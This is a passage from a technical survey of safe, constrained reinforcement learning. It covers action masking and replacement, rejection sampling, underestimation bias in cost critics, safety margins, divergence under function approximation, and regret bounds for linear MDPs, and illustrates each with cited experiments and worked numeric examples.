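Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, random replacement and projection on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same precomputed set of viable states, which allowed for bounded disturbances. They combined each method with five algorithms: DQN, TD3, soft actor-critic, and PPO with discrete and with continuous actions. They trained each combination ten times on each task, giving 50 runs per method per task.

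None of the protected agents broke the limits, while the unprotected ones still broke them after learning had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and corrected far fewer actions than projection. Storing the proposed actions with a penalty worked best for both methods and beat the average of the unprotected agents. Storing the executed actions helped projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO.

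Krasowski and colleagues identify two practical weaknesses of projection. An action on the boundary of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost none. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the program needed a backup action.

Aliasing may also explain why random replacement corrected fewer actions than projection. Suppose a larger steering angle always earns more reward. With projection, every proposal above 4 degrees earns as much as the best safe angle. With random replacement, such a proposal earns the average reward over the safe set, which is about the reward for 0 degrees, so the learner can earn more by proposing a large safe angle itself.

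The benchmark covers only two small stabilisation tasks, and its continuous mask worked only for box-shaped safe sets. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three masks for other convex shapes:

- The ray mask moves each proposal towards the centre of the safe set along a straight line, shrinking its distance in proportion.
- The generator mask describes the safe set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the agent chooses the weights.
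- The distributional mask removes the unsafe part of the actor's probability distribution and scales up the rest.

They trained PPO ten times for each combination of method and task. The table shows the average returns, where higher is better.

| Method | Navigation | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
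| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to test |

Masking did much better than replacement in navigation and walking, and about as well on the quadrotors. The walking robot's limit was a cap on power, not a safety rule. In this version of the 2D quadrotor, the effects of the two thrusts are linked, and Stolz and colleagues often could not find a suitable box-shaped safe set. The earlier ranking therefore reflects that particular mask more than masking in general.

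### Sampling until an action is safe

A program can apply the distributional mask by drawing actions from the actor until one is safe. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses this idea in a method called ARAM. ARAM needs only a test of whether an action is allowed, so the safe set can have any shape, including separate pieces.

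However, the program may have to draw many times to find a safe action. If the actor's proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, about 16 percent fall in the safe range, and the program needs about six draws on average. With a mean of 10, it needs about 740. An untrained actor's proposals can be even further from the safe range.

ARAM treats each rejected proposal as a step that leaves the state unchanged, earns no reward and carries a penalty. This trains the actor to propose allowed actions. ARAM trains a single actor that takes the penalty weight as an input, to avoid searching for the right weight. Hung and colleagues prove that the best allowed policy remains optimal in the modified problem.

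The experiments compared ARAM with four other methods on eight tasks, using five training runs for each. DPre+ and SPre+ use projection, NFWPO solves several optimisation problems per training step, and FlowPG uses a pretrained generative model to produce allowed actions. The table shows the share of the actor's proposals that met the limits on four of the tasks.

| Task | DPre+ | SPre+ | NFWPO | FlowPG | ARAM |
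|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 97% | 40% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Running robot | 35% | 78% | 97% | 78% | 78% |
| Network traffic | 0% | 4% | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Bike sharing, five zones | 13% | 31% | 84% | 68% | 77% |

ARAM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 57 seconds to choose a million actions for the running robot, while the other methods took 180 to 254 seconds. On several tasks, NFWPO proposed allowed actions at least as often as ARAM, but its training required much more computation. Every method tested also used projection as a backup, so sampling alone did not keep ARAM's actions within the limits.

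Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) object in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* that repeated sampling has no guaranteed time limit. After a fixed number of failed draws, their program switches to a random walk inside the safe set. The walk's running time is predictable when the set is convex and well-shaped.

They also correct an error in how the earlier distributional mask trained the actor. Removing unsafe proposals makes each safe action more likely, by a factor of about six when 16 percent of proposals are safe. The earlier mask ignored this factor, which affects the gradient because it changes as the actor learns. The new method estimates the factor from one box that fits inside the safe set and another that encloses it. On three benchmark tasks, the more accurate estimates improved performance significantly.

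## What goes wrong when neural networks estimate the values and the constraints?

A neural network's estimates can be wrong about an action's reward or its safety. If an exact test supplies the set of safe actions and a network estimates only the rewards, the agent may choose an action that earns less reward, but it never chooses an unsafe one. If a network also estimates the constraint, safety is no longer guaranteed. The lane-changing agent of Kalweit and colleagues used both methods for its constraints, with a planner checking the safety rule and a network predicting future lane changes for the comfort rule.

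### Errors in reward and errors in cost

Suppose the safe action set is exact, and the network's value for every safe action is within e of the correct one. The agent can then prefer a worse action only if the errors close the gap between the two, so its choice at each step is at most 2e worse than the best safe action. With discounting, these losses add up to at most

2e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the agent loses at most 2 units of reward over the whole run. Larger errors reduce the reward further, but they cannot put an unsafe action into the set.

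A constraint critic has to meet a stricter standard than a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as the actions stay in the right order, while underestimated costs can make the policy unsafe. The program compares the estimated cost with a threshold, so the estimate itself has to be right. At the parcel robot's junction, adding 5 to the Q-values of both routes doesn't change which route ranks higher, but subtracting 3 from both cost estimates puts the crowded lobby in the safe action set.

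### How unsafe actions pass the test

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true cost of 0.12, and the limit is 0.10. A critic estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each action has about a 25 percent chance of looking safe, so the chance that at least one of the ten looks safe is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

The critic's estimates are right on average, but the test selects the actions with the most favourable errors. The actions that pass have an average estimated cost of 0.082, and the restricted maximum then takes the one with the highest Q-value. Similar actions in one network partly share their errors. If all ten actions had the same error, the chance that at least one passes would fall to 25 percent, but whenever one passed, all ten would.

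The same selection can also distort the critic's training. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) consider a critic whose target includes the lowest estimated cost in the next state. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. With the ten actions above, it averages 0.074, although every true cost is 0.12. The critic learns this underestimate as the cost of reaching the state and passes it back to earlier states, where taking the minimum again can lower it further.

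The target for Kalweit and colleagues' multi-step constraint also tends to underestimate cost, even though it doesn't take a minimum. It uses the cost estimate of an action that has already passed the safety test, and an action is more likely to pass when its cost is underestimated.

### How large is the bias in practice?

Gao and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of two established algorithms, one that limits the size of each policy change and one that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In every environment they report, the critics clearly underestimated the cost during training.

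Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found the same bias early in training on robot-navigation tasks, and constraint violations in both training and tests. Costs are rare in these tasks, so most of the critic's data contain none. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs are the main obstacle in such tasks, more than the way the agent explores.

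Both studies limit the expected total cost of a run. They show that constraint critics are often biased, but they do not show how often an agent with an estimated safe action set would break its limit.

### Making the critic more cautious

Gao and colleagues correct the bias by adding an extra cost to states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states in a memory and finds the ten nearest to the current state. Before scaling, the extra cost is

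√( sum over the ten stored states of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) )

A stored state identical to the current one adds 1 to the sum, and one 0.1 away adds only 0.09. The program gives the extra cost more weight when the critic's estimates are lower than the costs of sampled runs, and less when the estimates are higher.

In tests with six training runs per method, MICE reduced violations in navigation tasks and stayed within the limit throughout training in four running tasks. Its bias approached zero. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the extra cost with a constant, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. This may be because a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't steer the agent away from the dangerous ones.

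Li and colleagues use several critics that each predict a range of possible total costs instead of one average. They pool these predictions, sort them and discard the lowest. If the predictions are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, their average is 2, and discarding the two zeros raises it to 3. Their full method, COX-Q, also restricts exploration that would raise the expected cost above the limit. In the navigation tasks they kept all the predictions, because discarding too many can slow learning when rewards and costs are rare. They made the policy cautious in those tasks by using the upper end of the predicted range.

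They also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator, with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test trips in each of three scenarios. In the table, SACLag and CAL are earlier methods based on Lagrange multipliers. TQC-ORAC uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q but explores without a limit on cost.

| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Trips that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
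|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACLag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 19 | 3,958 |
| TQC-ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 5 | 4,582 |

The last two columns are totals for all three scenarios. COX-Q had about half as many overtaking collisions as CAL, though more unsafe events during training. TQC-ORAC matched COX-Q's number of overtaking collisions, but only because it failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 trips in time. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

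Even COX-Q did not meet its limit. Each collision had a cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01. Without discounting, that allows one collision in 1,000 trips. COX-Q had 6 collisions per 1,000 trips at the intersection and about 50 per 1,000 when overtaking. Li and colleagues attribute all the methods' poor overtaking results partly to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

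Another approach is to train several critics separately and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average estimate. If five critics estimate a cost at 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, the average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.014. Adding two standard deviations gives 0.108, so the action fails a limit of 0.10. This method can't detect an error that all the critics share. Li and colleagues also warn that their own method, which trains every critic on the pooled predictions, may make the critics agree too closely in unfamiliar situations.

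When an agent learns from recordings, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the average estimated cost of unsafe and unrecorded actions above a chosen level, rather than relying on disagreement. The agent then avoids unrecorded actions even when they would have been safe.

### Safety margins and what they cost

An engineer can also tighten the limit instead of changing the critic. Reducing the 94 percent chance in the earlier example to 1 percent would require a limit of about 0.027 instead of 0.10. But an action with a true cost of 0.05, half the original limit, would then pass only about 22 percent of the time.

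This calculation assumes the engineer knows how the errors are distributed. In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead tune safety margins, called backoffs, until each limit holds throughout 99 percent of simulated runs. They train their constraint networks on the worst violation reached in each run, so the networks don't inherit errors from their own earlier predictions.

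The test case was a 240-hour process in which bacteria produce a blue pigment. The controller set the light and the nutrient inflow every 20 hours, and had to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to bacteria below their limits. The table shows the results of 400 simulated runs.

| Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Final pigment concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Q-learning without backoffs | 82% | 0.169 |
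| Constrained Q-learning with backoffs | 1% | 0.166 |
| Model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |

The backoffs removed almost all the violations and reduced the amount of product by less than 2 percent. This is a strong result for such a simple correction, but the same backoffs would allow more violations if a real tank varied more than the simulated one. The comparison also favours the learned controller, because the predictive controller was designed to meet its limits only on average.

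Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, set the margin during learning from the critic's temporal-difference errors, the differences between its estimates and its targets. A sample of past errors may miss the worst ones. The program therefore considers every error distribution within a certain distance of the sample and picks a margin that keeps the probability of a violation below 2 percent under the worst of them. The distance is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Its permitted size is

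ε = D · √( (2/n) · ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) )

where n is the number of recorded errors and D is the width of the range in which they can lie. With D = 0.2 volts and 98 percent confidence, ε is about 0.056 volts for 100 errors and 0.0056 for 10,000. The margin can therefore shrink as data accumulate, and it also shrinks if the errors themselves become smaller.

Kandel and Moura used the method to charge a simulated battery quickly without exceeding 3.6 volts. They did ten runs of 25 episodes each, with no protection in the first episode of each run. Of the other 240 episodes, 3 broke the limit, or 1.25 percent. That is consistent with the 2 percent target, but a method with a true rate of 3 percent would also break the limit in 3 or fewer of 240 episodes about 7 percent of the time.

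Kandel and Moura acknowledge that the guarantee also has a gap, because a temporal-difference error is not the same as the critic's true error. If a critic predicts zero cost everywhere and its data contain no violations, its temporal-difference errors are all zero. Its margin could then shrink to almost nothing just before the agent enters a dangerous region.

### When no action appears safe

A cautious test can reject every action. If a state has three safe actions, each with a true cost of 0.05, all three fail the test about 47 percent of the time with the threshold of 0.027, and the agent then follows a fallback rule.

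The published listings of constrained DQN contain no such rule. The lane-changing agent didn't need one because the program always allowed it to stay in its lane. Kandel and Moura's agent takes the action with the smallest predicted violation. This favours errors again, because the lowest of several estimates is likely to be too low. If engineers have separately tested an action such as emergency braking, using that action instead avoids the problem.

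The learning target has to use the same rule. Otherwise it values each state according to behaviour the agent won't follow, which is a flaw in Safe Policy Extraction. The fallback can also make the critic look more accurate in tests than it is. If a car brakes whenever the estimated set is empty, a low crash rate may be due more to the braking than to the critic, so an engineer should also count how often the fallback acts.

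### Small changes that move the target

Suppose the critic estimates that the robot will pass 2.01 people in the lobby, just above the limit of two. The restricted maximum at the junction is then 6, and the target for leaving the depot is 4.4. If the estimate falls to 1.99, the lobby joins the set of allowed actions and the target jumps to 8. In ordinary Q-learning, changing any value by 0.02 moves a target by at most 0.018.

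If the estimate keeps crossing the limit, so that the lobby is allowed half the time, the value of leaving the depot settles at around 6.2. The robot would then refuse a reward of 5 for handing its parcel to a courier, even though a safe delivery is worth only 4.4. The jumps can also affect the critic's later estimates if the costs it predicts depend on the policy, as they do with multi-step constraints.

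Rao and colleagues limit this feedback by learning the safety estimates faster than the task values. They acknowledge that their strict safety guarantee for tables doesn't hold for neural networks.

Kandel and Moura break the feedback loop with a critic that assumes the agent will take the safest available action from the next step on, so the critic's target doesn't depend on the Q-function. However, that target includes a minimum, which is the source of the bias that Gao and colleagues describe. An estimate close to the limit can also still make the Q-learning target jump, unless the engineer finishes training the critic and freezes it before starting Q-learning.

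### Can the values grow without limit?

The table-based proof relied on each update bringing the values closer together. With a network, updating one state's value also changes the values of other states, which can push the estimates further and further from the true values.

Suppose a single parameter w represents two states, A with value w and B with value 2w. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. A leads to B, and the recordings contain only this step. With γ = 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so each update changes w by

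α · (1.8w − w) = 0.8αw

With α = 0.1, w grows by 8 percent per update, from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates. If the recordings also included the run ending at B with no reward, updates at B would move w back towards zero.

The growth can occur when a method combines three things that Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad": function approximation, targets based on the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, note that DQN combines all three and still learned to play many Atari games, so divergence is a risk rather than the normal outcome. But *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) cites counterexamples in which Q-learning provably diverges with linear approximation, and others in which nonlinear approximators diverge even on data from the policy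 they evaluate.

A target network slows this kind of growth but doesn't always stop it. If the program freezes the target's w at 1 and trains until the error disappears, w becomes 1.8. After the program copies that value to the target and trains again, w becomes 3.24.

Restricting the maximum can help or harm. Suppose B has two actions, with values 2w and w/2.

- If the action with value 2w is unsafe, the restricted target is 0.45w and w shrinks to zero. Ordinary Q-learning diverges from any positive start.
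- If the action with value 2w is the safe one and w starts at −1, ordinary Q-learning takes the higher value, −0.5, and recovers. The restricted update has to use −2, and w falls without limit.

If B has only one safe action, the restricted update has only one value to maximize over, so it evaluates a single policy. Learning can still diverge if the data come from a different policy, as De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*.

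They fix this by learning a separate value for each number of remaining steps. The target for each value uses the value for one step fewer, so no value appears in its own target and the feedback loop is gone. In the example, the one-step parameter goes to zero, and then the two-step parameter does too.

The truncated constraint values of Kalweit and colleagues, J_1 to J_H, have the same structure, so they should be more stable than an ordinary critic. The full benefit doesn't carry over, though, because De Asis and colleagues assume that different horizons share no parameters, while Kalweit and colleagues estimate them all with one network. The constraint values also depend on the policy, which comes from an ordinary Q-function that can still diverge.

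Errors can also grow from one horizon to the next, even though they stay finite. If A and B keep their one-to-two ratio and there is no discounting, the error doubles with each horizon. An error of 0.1 in J_1 then becomes 1.6 in J_5, which is serious when the limit is two lane changes.

An engineer could learn the reward values the same way. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, stopping after 44 steps changes a value by less than 0.1, but the program must then learn 44 value functions. De Asis and colleagues prove that this version of Q-learning converges with linear approximation. Their main conditions are that a fixed policy collects the data and that values for shorter horizons are already closer to their final levels than values for longer horizons.

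### When the recordings contain no safe action

Constrained DQN can learn from a fixed set of recordings, but they may not show what happens after a safe action. If every recorded trip went through the lobby, the restricted maximum at the junction has to use the network's value for the corridor, which was never corrected against data. If that value is 50, the target for leaving the depot is −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44 instead of the correct 4.4.

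Batch-constrained Q-learning avoids such guesses. Lim and colleagues describe it as learning a model of the recorded behaviour and choosing only among actions sampled from that model. It restricts the maximum to familiar actions, whereas constrained Q-learning restricts it to safe ones. The table shows the value each method would use at the junction, and the value under a combined rule that allows only actions that are both safe and recorded.

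| Routes in the recordings | Constrained Q-learning | Batch-constrained Q-learning | Safe and recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby only | The corridor's untrained value | 10, through the crowd | No action left |
| Corridor only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 10, through the crowd | 6 |

The combined rule is the most reliable of the three, but its set is empty in the first case, and more training on the same recordings can't fill it. The engineer needs trips through the corridor, a model that predicts them, or a fallback whose value is known from another source.

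### What theory guarantees with linear approximation

Researchers have proved guarantees for function approximation that is much simpler than neural networks. In a linear Markov decision process, the engineer describes each state-action pair by d known features. The transition probabilities and rewards must be weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use the restricted maximum in this setting and learn the safe action sets at the same time. The costs must be weighted sums of the features too. In each episode, their algorithm works as follows:

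1. Find all the cost weights that are plausible given the measurements so far.
2. Allow an action only if its cost is within the limit for every plausible set of weights.
3. Fit the Q-function to the reward plus the highest next value among the allowed actions, and add a bonus for actions with uncertain values.
4. In each state, take the allowed action with the highest value.

With high probability, the agent never breaks the limit, even during training. Its regret relative to the best safe policy grows no faster than κ · √(d³H³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here T is the total number of steps, H is the length of an episode and

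κ = 2H / (limit − cost of the known safe action) + 1

The formula relies on the strong assumption that the agent starts with a known safe action in every state and knows its cost. For ten-step episodes, κ is 41 if this cost is 0.5 below the limit and 201 if it is only 0.1 below. If the agent doesn't know the cost, it has to repeat the action to measure it. With 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.1, this would take at least 14,000 repetitions, more than the training run allows.

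The agent must also be able to move gradually from the known action towards any other. Suppose a robot can stand still at a cost of 0.02 or drive at a speed between 0 and 1. Each unit of speed adds an unknown cost of at most 0.5, and the limit is 0.10. The robot can safely try a speed of 0.16. If its measurements show that the added cost is at most 0.2 per unit, it can go up to 0.4. If it could only stand still or drive at full speed, it could never test full speed, even if full speed were safe.

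Amani and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic problems with five features and three-step episodes. It broke no limits in 10,000 episodes, averaged over 20 runs, while a standard algorithm with a fixed penalty for costs broke some. The standard algorithm earned more reward when it knew the limits exactly, so the difference is the reward lost by having to learn them.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) also keeps the agent safe at every step, and proves that the agent's regret must depend on the problem's safety parameters. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the policy used in every episode to keep expected total cost within a limit. It assumes the agent already has a policy that stays strictly within that limit.

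*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) assumes that every state has at least one safe action, but not that the agent knows it in advance. The algorithm deliberately uses low estimates of cost, the opposite of a conservative critic, so that the agent tries actions of uncertain safety early and learns which ones to avoid. A growing penalty then keeps it away from actions it has found to be unsafe.

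For linear costs, the total violation over K episodes grows no faster than H · √(dK), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Safe steps don't offset unsafe ones in this total. Running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average per episode. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with √K, so an agent that starts without this knowledge cannot, in general, avoid violations while it learns.
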